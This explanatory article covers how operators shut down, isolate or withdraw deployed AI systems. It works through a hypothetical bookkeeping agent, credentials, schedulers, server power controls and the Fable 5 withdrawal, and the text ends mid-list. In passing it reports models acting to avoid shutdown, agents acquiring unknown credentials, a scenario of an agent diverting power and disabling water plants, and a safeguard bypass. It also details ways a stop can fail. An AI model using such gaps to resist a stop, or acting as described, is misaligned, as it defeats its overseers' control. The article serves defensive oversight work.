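# Remote shutdown and isolation of AI systems, and loss of contact with the machines they run on

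## What an AI system runs on and who can reach it

Remote shutdown of an AI system means ending its computation from outside the room where its machines are, so that it does not resume without a new decision. Isolation means cutting the system's connections to other machines while its computation continues. People usually do either by sending commands over a network, which can fail. A machine that has stopped responding may be off, or it may be running normally but unreachable.

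Engineers have restarted and disconnected distant servers for decades. AI safety researchers also worry that a system might do harm faster than people can respond, or might work against attempts to halt it. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research says in AFP's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that the image of a single switch is misleading, since no one person controls AI as a whole. AFP adds that whoever controls the machines and services a particular system depends on can stop that system.

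### The parts of a deployed system

A hypothetical bookkeeping company offers small businesses an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and schedules payments at the client's bank. The company is the operator, meaning whoever runs the system day to day. It runs a licensed copy of another company's model on 100 servers rented from a cloud provider, 50 in data center A and 50 in data center B. A third site, C, houses the stored copy from which all the servers load the model, and the login service, which checks identities and issues access.

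This arrangement is ordinary. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an out-of-control agent runs on a licensed model and leased data center space. The paper also points out that running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have trained it.

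The model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. The model runs only when a compute node (one server, with its processors, memory and network connection) loads the weights from storage into memory and starts calculating. In the example, 40 of the 50 nodes at each site run the model.

The other ten run the agent program, the ordinary software that calls the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. Engineers often call this software the harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) separates the harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes back into inputs, from the scaffold, which gives the model access to particular tools and services. "Agent program" here covers both.

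*Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, explains that a model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the caller puts back into its input. The agent program therefore stores the record of which invoices the agent has handled. If a model node fails halfway through a task, the program can send the same record to another node and continue.

It can also send the record to another model. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can call a competitor's. Nguyen says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That conclusion applies to a bare loop that somebody has already copied to unknown machines, but not to the bookkeeping service,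 whose program needs client records, bank access and particular servers to do anything useful.

### From a line of text to a payment

Suppose a client forwards an invoice for $1,200 from a paper supplier. The agent program sends the model the client's message and a list of available tools, including one that schedules payments, with the input format for each. The model returns a structured block of text containing the payment tool's name, the supplier's account number, the amount and a date. A marker in the response shows that the output ended in a tool call. No money is on its way yet, because the payment is still only a description in a server's memory.

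Conventional software does the rest:

1. The agent program extracts the account number, amount and date from the block and runs the code that the operator wrote for this tool.
2. That code attaches the credential for the client's bank account and submits an order over the network.
3. The bank's computers check the credential, record the order and send back a confirmation.
4. The agent program sends the model a new request, containing the exchange so far and the confirmation.
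5. The cycle repeats until a response arrives without a tool call, usually because the model has produced its final answer.

This description of the loop follows *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who use its Claude models. The guide states, "The model never runs anything on its own." *Tool use*, the equivalent guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the same arrangement for the models AWS hosts.

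Because execution is a separate step, the operator can add a check before it. *Agentao* (2026), a design for an agent program, routes every call the model proposes through a permission engine. The engine allows the call, denies it or holds it for confirmation, depending on the tool, its inputs and the operator's policy. The bookkeeping company could allow payments under $500 and hold the $1,200 one until an employee approves it.

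In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) relies heavily on this separation, arguing that output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect unless a program executes it. That is right, but how reassuring it is depends on the tool. A payment tool accepts an account, an amount and a date, and a check can compare each with the invoice. But Anthropic publishes a standard tool for running shell commands, the typed instructions that control a whole computer. With that tool, the model's text can itself be a program, so a check has to determine what arbitrary code will do.

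Some actions do not pass through the operator's software. When an operator uses Anthropic's hosted service, part of the agent program runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic's servers run the web search and code execution tools, and they may complete several operations before the operator's program receives any response.

Once the bank has the payment order, the order no longer depends on the model or the agent program. Perez lists messages sent, orders placed and records changed among the effects that no interruption undoes, wherever in the system the interruption occurs.

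### Who holds which part

The bookkeeping service depends on at least six parties: the developer, the operator, the cloud provider, the owner of each data center, the network carriers and the electric utilities. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given means of stopping a system, whether or not they developed or own the technology.

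Whether a developer can switch off a model depends on where the weights run. If customers reach the model through the developer's own service, the developer can stop answering requests. Perez recounts how Anthropic did so on June 12, 2026, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore worldwide access until July 1. The developer in the bookkeeping example cannot do this because it handed over a copy of the weights under a license, and the license is a contract that gives it no technical control over the servers. The developer in Colgan and colleagues' scenario is in the same position. Its terms govern what the customer may build and sell, but it has no operational control over the agent or the hardware.

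The operator controls the agent program, its settings and the credentials the operator has issued. It also controls the rented servers for as long as its account with the cloud provider works. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power, but that stopping it gets harder once it has been free to act beyond its initial environment.

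The cloud provider owns the servers and the software that assigns them to customers. It can withdraw any of the 100 machines or close the operator's account. One such provider, CoreWeave, specializes in AI computing. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it ran 43 data centers with over 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025, up from 10 data centers and about 70 megawatts two years earlier. It also runs the storage, the fiber backbone between its sites and the software that manages each node from installation to retirement. Some customers get a whole machine without a hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several tenants. Even then, dedicated processors in its data centers handle networking and keep customers isolated from one another.

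Large developers also rent computing from other companies. By early 2026 Anthropic had made long-term commitments of more than $417 billion for computing, covering 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warns in the prospectus that relying on a few partners could harm its access to computing. Later figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* include at least $110 billion committed to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029.

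The data center may belong to the cloud provider or to a landlord who rents out space, power and cooling (colocation). Whoever runs the building can cut power to one row of machines or to all of them. A network carrier can stop carrying the service's traffic, but the servers keep computing, and a data center usually has several carriers. Colgan and colleagues observe that blocking every path means reaching many private companies, and that one missed path is enough to keep a system connected. The utility can cut power to the whole building, including every other tenant, but the machines may keep running on on-site backup power, as they did in two recent events when data centers lost the grid.

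### The work path and the control path

Invoices, calls to the model and payment orders travel over the work path, the network route for the system's own traffic. The operator's commands travel over the control path. To add or remove a server at site A, for example, one of the company's engineers sends a command to the cloud provider's management interface, and the provider's software carries it out.

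The nearest industry terms are data plane and control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces them to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules and the control plane creates and distributes those rules. In a cloud, launching a server is a control plane action, and the work the server then does belongs to the data plane. The two planes have different functions but can share equipment. If management commands reach site A through the same fiber and switches as the invoices, one fault cuts off both. Engineers call a control path out-of-band when it shares no equipment with the work path.

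Cloud companies design the data plane to keep working when the control plane fails. Control planes are statistically more likely to fail, according to AWS's *Static stability*, so the data plane is built to continue with its existing state. A running server can keep processing while the interface for inspecting or replacing it is down, as BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* describes. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in US-EAST-1* also advises customers to set up spare servers in advance, so that recovering from a fault requires no new commands. This design suits a hospital or a bank, but it is a problem for an operator trying to stop a system, because the system keeps working when the control path fails.

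Both paths depend on credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program use an account, machine or service. In a sample request in Anthropic's documentation, the calling program sends a secret key along with its request to the model. The bookkeeping agent needs a key for the model nodes and another for each client's bank. The company's engineers hold separate credentials for the management interface.

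A service that receives a request checks its credential and generally has no other way of knowing who or what sent it. An agent whose credentials cover only invoices and payments has no authority to add or delete servers. If an engineer lends it a management credential to save time, its tool calls can also reach the control path. In an interview with IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommended giving each agent workload its own identity, with access to specific resources that the operator can revoke. If the agent uses an employee's password instead, revoking that password also locks out the employee. The operator's list of credentials may also be incomplete. Colgan and colleagues report signs from testing that agents have acquired and used credentials and accounts their operators did not know about.

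Changing a credential requires its own working control path. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role and changing a password as control plane actions of its identity service. BTW Media notes that this control plane sits in a single region for most commercial customers, although the systems that apply existing permissions may be spread around the world. An operator can therefore lose the ability to change permissions while the old ones continue to work.

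### What the example needs to keep working

In the bookkeeping service, site C is that single region. Its login service issues credentials that last one hour, so each running agent program has to fetch new ones before they expire. The cloud provider owns the buildings at A and C and rents space from a landlord at B.

| What the service needs | Where it is | Who holds it | When the service needs it |
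| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity and cooling | A, B and C | Utilities, the cloud provider, the landlord at B | All the time |
| 80 model nodes and 20 agent program nodes | A and B | Cloud provider, rented to the operator | All the time |
| Weights | Stored at C, with a working copy in each model node's memory | Operator, under the developer's license | When a model node starts |
| Task records | A and B | Operator | At every step of a task |
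| Fresh credentials | Login service at C | Operator | Every hour |
| Links from A and B to C | Between the sites | Cloud provider and carriers | Every hour, and when a model node starts |
| Links to clients and banks | Outside the sites | Carriers | For each invoice and payment |
| Bank accounts | The clients' banks | Banks and clients | For each payment |
| Management interface | Cloud provider's own systems | Cloud provider | To add, change or remove servers |

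The last column matters as much as the others. If site A loses its link to C at ten past the hour, its model nodes still have the weights in memory and its agent programs have valid credentials, so payments can continue for most of an hour. A model node that restarts during that time cannot load the weights and stays idle.

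## What counts as switched off

A model node that sits idle because it cannot reach site C is still switched on. It has power, and it can take requests again once the link returns. Everyday terms often don't make such distinctions. A law-firm article published by Mondaq defines a kill switch as any technical means of preventing access to technology, which covers both a refused login and a data center without power. "Recall" is also imprecise. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. As Perez points out, the recall was a software update, and every car stayed on the road.

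### Six measures that differ in what they leave running

The bookkeeping company, or someone else with control over part of its service, could take any of these measures.

| Measure | What happens | What still exists or runs | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | Computation ends on every node, and nothing restarts it automatically | Stored weights, task records, orders already at the banks | Someone decides to start the nodes again |
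| Suspension | Computation halts and the nodes save their state | The same, plus the exact point each task had reached | A resume command or a timer |
| Throttling | A limit slows the agent, for example to ten payments an hour | Everything, at a lower rate | Raise the limit |
| Withdrawal of access | The service refuses requests from some or all users | Weights, servers and any users who still have access | Accept requests again |
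| Isolation | The nodes lose their connections to other machines | Computation on whatever the nodes already hold | Reconnect them |
| Deletion of weights | Someone erases stored copies of the file | Copies in memory, copies elsewhere, the agent program | Restore another copy or train the model again |

A suspended server and one that is shut down may look identical for an hour, but they differ in what it takes to start them again. A suspension that a timer will end at midnight is not a shutdown, because the system can resume without a new decision. A suspension that only an employee can lift is much closer to a shutdown, although the agent will still resume its old tasks partway through.

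Throttling mainly gives people time to respond. If the agent is paying fraudulent invoices, a limit of ten payments an hour gives employees a chance to notice, but the agent can still make ten fraudulent payments an hour.

Deleting a model's weights may not stop it from running. If an engineer erases the weights at site C, all 80 model nodes keep answering requests, because each has a working copy in memory. They fail only when they next restart. The developer still has the original file, and its other customers may have copies. Deletion makes a shutdown hard to reverse if the nodes are shut down first and every copy is deleted.

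### Judging whether a stop has worked

A good stop is complete, prompt, lasting, verifiable and safe. Whether it is complete depends on what else could carry on the same activity. Switching off site A achieves little if site B takes over its invoices. How prompt it must be depends on how fast the harm arrives. An hour is soon enough to block a payment dated next week, but in one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

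Industrial accidents show that a stopped machine may not stay stopped. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a case in which a worker accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the robot's arm struck the colleague's hand. In another case, a worker cleaned a sensor, which then signaled the robot to resume its program. Factories guard against the first kind of accident with lockout, in which a worker locks the energy source in the off position so that nobody else can turn it back on. Servers need a similar safeguard because the software that manages large groups of them commonly restarts any program that exits, on the assumption that the exit was a fault. An operator who ends the agent program without changing that setting may find it running again within seconds.

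In July 2013, shutting down a locomotive released a parked train above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An engineer had left the train, which carried 7.7 million liters of crude oil, on a slope with too few hand brakes set to hold it. Air brakes helped hold it, but they needed a running locomotive. After the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

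Verifying that a system is switched off requires stronger evidence than a failed request, such as the power draw of its rack or the cloud provider's list of running servers.

Safety is the hardest of these qualities to specify. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state", but according to Perez, the requirement leaves open what counts as a safe state. Stopping safely can also conflict with stopping promptly, a problem machine builders have dealt with for decades.

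### Stop categories, escalators and process plants

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories according to what happens to the power. The motor manufacturer JVL quotes the relevant clause, 9.2.2, in one of its manuals, and Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* gives nearly the same wording:

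- Category 0 removes power from the actuators (the motors, valves and other parts that move things) immediately. This is an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the actuators powered until they have brought the machine to a controlled stop, and then removes the power.
- Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays available afterwards.

In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path and loses power once it has stopped moving. Under the equivalent American standard, a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state, according to the trade magazine Control Design.

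An escalator can be stopped abruptly because people can still use it as a staircase. Perez describes a "glide stop" for routine halts, which brings the steps to rest within 60 inches. The emergency button stops them at once and can throw riders off balance, but that risk is acceptable when someone's clothing has caught in the steps.

A chemical plant has no such resting state. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release that operators were trying to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of shutdown in advance. Sensors trigger valves that bring the plant to a defined safe state, and in a common design a loss of power or signal also moves it toward that state. Under US law, a court order halting work at an imminently dangerous workplace must let in the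 people needed to stop operations "in a safe and orderly manner".

A model node that loses power in the middle of a calculation loses the calculation, but this by itself harms nobody. The danger comes from what the agent has already started elsewhere.

### What an agent leaves behind

A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of these. Suppose the agent in the bookkeeping service has arranged for the $1,200 to go to the paper supplier on Friday. If the company shuts down all 100 servers on Wednesday, the bank will still make the payment on Friday.

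A half-finished transaction causes more trouble. Suppose the power fails after the bank records a payment order but before the agent program stores the confirmation. When the program restarts, its record contains no payment, so the agent may pay the supplier again. Programmers can prevent this by giving each order a unique reference, so the bank rejects a repeat. But Perez reports that many deployed agents still lack safeguards for transactions or a way to roll back their actions.

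The cloud provider's scheduler may also have a job that starts the agent program at 2 a.m. every night to look for overdue invoices. Unless someone removes that job, the program will start again at 2 a.m.

An orderly stop, the counterpart of category 1, could run as follows:

1. Engineers remove the nightly job and any setting that restarts failed programs.
2. The agent program stops accepting invoices.
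3. It finishes or abandons the tool calls in progress and stores the results.
4. Employees compare its records with each bank's list of pending orders and cancel the ones they do not want.
5. Engineers revoke the agent's credentials and end the computation on all nodes.

The order of the steps matters because an engineer who revokes the bank keys before checking the pending orders may have no quick way to cancel them, unless the company or its clients can access the accounts separately. If the engineers stop after the fourth step and leave the nodes powered and ready, the result resembles category 2.

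The drawback is that the agent program has to behave properly for several more minutes. When the agent is the suspected problem, the company should start by revoking the bank keys, even though that leaves half-finished transactions for employees to sort out. Revoking the keys is the nearest equivalent of a category 0 stop, which cuts power to a machine's moving parts but not necessarily to its controller. The model may go on producing payment requests, but no new ones reach a bank. The company can then end the computation.

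Some harm continues even after a well-ordered stop. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls energy allocation diverts power to its own computation and disables the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants need days to recover, so halting the agent does not immediately restore the water supply.

### Which copy is "the system"

An instruction to stop "the AI" doesn't specify whether to stop the model or the system. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system as an application that combines one or more models with other components. The bookkeeping company can shut down its system completely while the same model still runs for the developer's other customers.

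"Instance" is ambiguous too. It often means one running copy of the weights, but a conversation need not stay on one copy. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to tell one AI from another, explains that a single processor can handle many conversations in parallel and that several machines may contribute to the same conversation at different stages. Ending one process may therefore briefly interrupt a dozen clients' tasks without ending any of them. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the self of such a system as literally a transcript combined with a program, which makes it easy to copy.

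In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) identify an AI by its goals. If every instance of a model shares the same goals, ending one conversation does not shut the AI down, because the other instances go on pursuing them. If each conversation has its own goals, set by its user's requests, ending it is a shutdown. They apply this to Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its models, which the company made partly because models had acted to avoid shutdown. They argue that keeping the weights will not have the desired effect if each conversation has its own goals.

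A model's own answer to what counts as being switched off depends on its training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were a file of weights and would end when no copy remained. Others learned that they were a running process and would end with it, even if someone replayed its context. Hao and Ho then proposed to end a model's process, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute. The versions that identified with their weights approved in 74% of responses when the substitute was an identical deployment and in 18% when it was an unrelated model. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 47% and 58%. The results suggest that an operator cannot find out what counts as a shutdown by asking the model, though choices in written scenarios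 do not show how a model would act during a real one.

A more practical approach is to name the activity that has to end, then look for every process, copy and standing instruction that could continue it. Three awkward cases show how this works.

Suppose an engineer ends a process at site A while a copy of the model is still running at site B. If B receives the task record, the task continues and only a node has shut down. If the record stays at A and nobody else can use it, the task has ended, even though the model is still running. Whether the copy at B matters then depends on why the engineer stopped the process. If the problem was a bad instruction in one client's record, it disappears with the task, but a dangerous tendency in the weights would still be present at B and in every other copy.

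Encrypting the stored weights and withholding the key prevents new nodes from loading the model. This blocks a restart but does not stop nodes that already have the decrypted weights in memory. Once those nodes are off, the block lasts until someone with the key decides to lift it. Destroying every copy of the key has the same effect as deleting the weights, provided the encryption is sound and no unencrypted copy survives.

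A paused training run is a suspension. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's current weights and the other numbers needed to continue training. Halting the processors loses only the work since the last checkpoint, and training can resume from there weeks later. The pause stops the model from improving through training, but anyone with access to the checkpoint can still load it and run the model in the meantime.

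### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew them on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive security work. After Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government issued an export control directive covering both models.

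According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require a shutdown. Americans lost access only because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

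An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The models were still up when the deadline passed. Anthropic says the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. That evening the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It received a reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive. For him, the cutoff happened within about a minute, so nearly all the delay came before it.

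The error message recommended Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. An agent program that switched to it could continue its tasks, so withdrawing the two models did not necessarily stop the agents that used them.

Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. On July 1, Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow. By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Aviation regulators return grounded fleets to service in a similar way. According to Perez, each Boeing 737 MAX could fly again in the United States only after a specified list of corrections had been made to it.

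Mondaq's article says the government forced Anthropic to turn the models off, and the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also suggests that the machines had stopped running. Anthropic, however, describes a withdrawal of access. Willison's script could detect that requests were failing, but not whether any server had stopped. Anthropic's two statements mention neither deleted weights nor idle servers. Government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards by June 30, which suggests that the model was running somewhere during the withdrawal. By that date the approved US organizations also had access to Mythos 5 again. It uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, which was still unavailable to the public.

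## How an operator stops a machine from a distance

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 by refusing requests, and nobody outside the company could tell whether any server had stopped. An operator who wants to stop the computation itself can act at several levels, from one conversation to a whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call these "intervention levels" and assign each one or more "intervention owners."

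The table covers seven levels for a service like the bookkeeping company's. The times are rough and assume a working control path.

| Level | Route of the command | What must still work | Rough time | What else stops | How to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End a session | Operator's network, to the agent program | The agent program | Seconds | Nothing outside that task | No new entries in the task record |
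| Revoke credentials | Internet, to the login service or the bank | That service's control plane | Seconds to minutes | Anything else that uses the same credentials | Refused requests in the service's log |
| Stop the process | Scheduler, then management software on the node | Both, and the link between them | Up to about 30 seconds | Other tasks in the same process | The node reports that the process has ended |
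| Delete the virtual machine | Cloud provider's management interface, then the hypervisor | Both | Seconds to minutes | Every program in that virtual machine | The provider's list of machines |
| Power off the server | Management network, to a controller inside the server | The controller and its standby power | Seconds if forced, minutes if orderly | Every virtual machine on the server | Power state read from the controller |
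| Switch off the rack | Management network, or a person at the rack | Remote-controlled power units, or staff on site | Seconds, after minutes of preparation | All the rack's servers and switches | Power readings and indicator lights |
| Shut the facility | Building controls, or a call to the site | Staff and electrical switches | Seconds in an emergency, hours if orderly | Every tenant | Electricity meters |

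The order is only approximate. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that one level can offer both narrow and broad actions. Someone who controls a network can block one address or many, and someone who controls a data center can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Revoking a login that every agent shares stops far more than powering off one server.

### Sessions and credentials

An operator ends a session by telling the agent program to drop a task. This is quick and disturbs nobody else, but it works only if the agent program is behaving properly.

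Revoking credentials does not depend on the agent program, because the service that receives the request refuses it. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, combines both measures in its Agent Kill Switch product. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only for services that check the blocked credentials.

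Revoking a key can also leave a program with access. A long-term key works until someone disables it, while a temporary credential, like those the login service at site C issues, expires by itself. Temporary credentials from Amazon's AWS last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that once AWS has issued one, nobody can revoke it directly. If an engineer disables only the long-term key that a program used to obtain a temporary credential, the program can keep using the temporary credential until it expires.

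The operator can instead change what the credential allows, because AWS checks permissions at every request. On AWS, programs usually get temporary credentials by taking on a role, which is a named set of permissions. A rule that denies the role all permissions also blocks requests made with credentials already issued for it, though this may take a few minutes. The rule also cuts off everyone else who uses the role. To avoid that, the operator can label each agent's session when it starts and later deny only the sessions with that agent's label.

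Another rule denies only requests made with credentials issued before a chosen time. This works well against a thief who has copied a temporary credential, because legitimate users can log in again. It does not stop an agent that can still request new credentials. It has no effect on requests signed with a long-term key, as AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* notes. To shut an agent out completely, the operator has to disable its long-term keys and deny its role. The operator also has to check resources that have their own access lists, such as storage folders.

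### Schedulers that restart programs

A company with 100 servers starts programs through a scheduler, such as the widely used open-source system Kubernetes, rather than by hand. The operator declares what should be running, for example 20 copies of the agent program. Kubernetes repeatedly compares that declaration with what is actually running and corrects any difference.

Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes what happens when an engineer deletes one copy of a program. The kubelet, the management software on the node, has a termination signal sent to the program, which gives it a chance to finish its work. If the program is still running after a grace period, 30 seconds by default, it is sent a kill signal, which the operating system enforces whether or not the program cooperates.

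The program then comes back unless the engineer has changed the declaration. Kubernetes no longer counts a copy that is shutting down, so it creates a replacement, possibly on another node. If the engineer logs in to the node and kills the process without deleting the copy, the kubelet restarts the process in place. By default it does so even when the program exited normally. If the engineer keeps killing the process, the kubelet keeps restarting it, waiting 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes. Stopping the kubelet doesn't help either, because the programs on the node keep running without it.

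The engineer has to remove the declaration first. Kubernetes' *Delete a StatefulSet* describes how to remove one kind of program completely. The engineer deletes the object that maintains the program's copies, waits for the grace period to end, and only then deletes the storage.

Software for large AI clusters restarts work in a similar way. NVIDIA's Mission Control regularly saves the state of a job. If hardware fails, the software isolates the faulty part, moves the work to healthy nodes and restarts the job "without manual intervention", according to the DGX GB200 user guide (NVIDIA, 2025). If an engineer cuts power to one node without canceling the job, the software may therefore restart it on other nodes.

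### Virtual machines and servers

Many rented servers are virtual machines, which share a physical server under a hypervisor. When the operator deletes one through the cloud provider's management interface, the hypervisor ends it regardless of what is running inside. Stopping a virtual machine usually keeps its disk, while deleting it may erase the disk and any evidence on it. Cloud providers offer a setting that automatically replaces missing machines, so the operator has to turn off that setting first, as with the scheduler.

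An operator can turn off a physical server by sending a command to its baseboard management controller. DMTF's *DSP0266 1.19.0*, the specification for the Redfish standard, describes this controller as typically an independent microprocessor with its own firmware. It monitors and manages the server out-of-band, so it can keep working when the main operating system has crashed or no longer accepts logins. In a troubleshooting guide for its server boards, Intel says that such management functions don't depend on the main processors and can be available even when the server is powered down.

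Two standards define the commands: the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) and the newer Redfish. In June 2020, IPMI's promoters (Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NEC and Intel) announced that they planned no further updates and encouraged a move to something more modern, according to a notice on Intel's website. Redfish does the same job as IPMI with ordinary web requests.

*OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces* (Geissler, 2020) matches Redfish commands to their IPMI equivalents for OpenBMC, open-source firmware for these controllers. Redfish's "GracefulShutdown", which corresponds to a soft shutdown in IPMI, lets the operating system close its programs before the power goes off. "ForceOff", or "power down" in IPMI, turns the server off at once. An engineer has to choose carefully, because "ForceRestart" and "PowerCycle" also interrupt the server but then start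 it again.

The bookkeeping company probably cannot use these commands itself. A cloud provider normally does not give customers access to the management controllers. When a customer asks to stop a server, the provider's software sends the controllers the commands.

The DGX GB200, a large AI machine, has 72 AI processors in 18 trays per rack. An installation uses several separate networks. One connects to the management controllers in the server trays, the network switches and the power supplies, while others carry the calculations and the data. The control path is therefore out-of-band inside the rack, but control traffic may share the cables leading out of the building with other traffic.

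Anyone with a management credential can use the same route to turn a server shut down this way back on, unless the operator withdraws that credential or cuts the power upstream of the server. NVIDIA warns that the power button leaves standby power on for as long as the machine is plugged in. The management controller needs that standby power to accept a start-up command.

### Racks and buildings

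Cutting a rack's power removes standby power too, but the rack may have more than one supply. The DGX GB200 draws about 120 kilowatts through eight power shelves, which convert the building's supply for the rack. The rack can keep running if half of them fail, so an operator has to turn off all eight to cut its power. NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence* puts this step third, after halting the compute nodes and then the switches that link their processors. It then calls for waiting at least three minutes while the power supplies' capacitors discharge.

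Cutting power to some racks requires a person on site. Turning off the circuit breakers on some power units for Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Cray supercomputers takes a screwdriver, according to HPE's *Power Off Compute Cabinets*. The units stay live after their breakers are off, so removing all power means unplugging them or disconnecting the building's supply. The procedure starts after someone has shut down the jobs and system software.

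A rack may also share equipment with machines that have to stay on. HPE warns against switching off a cooling unit that is still cooling other equipment. If a cabinet also holds disks for a shared file system, its power has to stay on longer.

The last level is the whole building. Staff can shut down its machines in order, with the cooling still running, which may take hours. Many data centers also have an emergency power-off control that cuts all power, including the battery-backed supply, and stops every tenant's work without warning. Using it to stop the bookkeeping company's agent would almost certainly do more damage than the fraudulent invoices. It would make sense only if the harm were very serious and nobody could tell which machines were causing it.

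### Confirming that a machine has stopped

A reply that reports success may mean only that the command arrived. Under the Redfish standard, a controller can accept a request and finish the work later, and a code in its reply shows whether the work is already finished. To confirm the result, the engineer has to query the controller for the machine's power state afterwards. On BlueField, a line of NVIDIA network processors that run their own operating system, the power state after a successful shutdown is "Paused" rather than "Off".

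A more dangerous error is for a scheduler's list to omit a program that is still running. If a node is unreachable, Kubernetes cannot detect whether its programs are still running. For programs that must never run twice under the same identity, it keeps the old record and waits. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that an engineer can override this and delete the record immediately. The program may still be running on the unreachable node, however, and the scheduler may start a second copy. In the bookkeeping service, both copies could pay the paper supplier. The Kubernetes project recommends either confirming that the node is dead before removing it from the list or waiting for the connection to return, when the kubelet completes the deletion.

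An operator who checks too soon after cutting the power may wrongly conclude that it is still on. On one HPE cabinet, a light on each power supply stays amber for about 30 seconds after someone opens the breakers.

An operator can best confirm that a machine has stopped by checking equipment that had no part in carrying out the command, for example by looking for a drop in the rack's power draw. Similarly, if a login service reports that it has blocked an AI agent that sends orders to banks, the operator can check that the banks have stopped receiving valid orders from it.

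### A full stop of the bookkeeping service

Suppose an employee notices that the agent has scheduled payments to a supplier the client has never heard of. Because the agent is under suspicion, the company cannot rely on it to wind down its own work.

1. At 2:02 an engineer ends that client's session. Four minutes later, similar payments appear for a second client, and the company decides to stop the whole service.
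2. At 2:08 engineers disable the agent's keys at every bank. The clients log in to their own accounts and start canceling the suspect orders.
3. At 2:12 engineers deny all permissions to the agent's role at site C. Without this step, a credential issued at 2:10 would work until 3:10.
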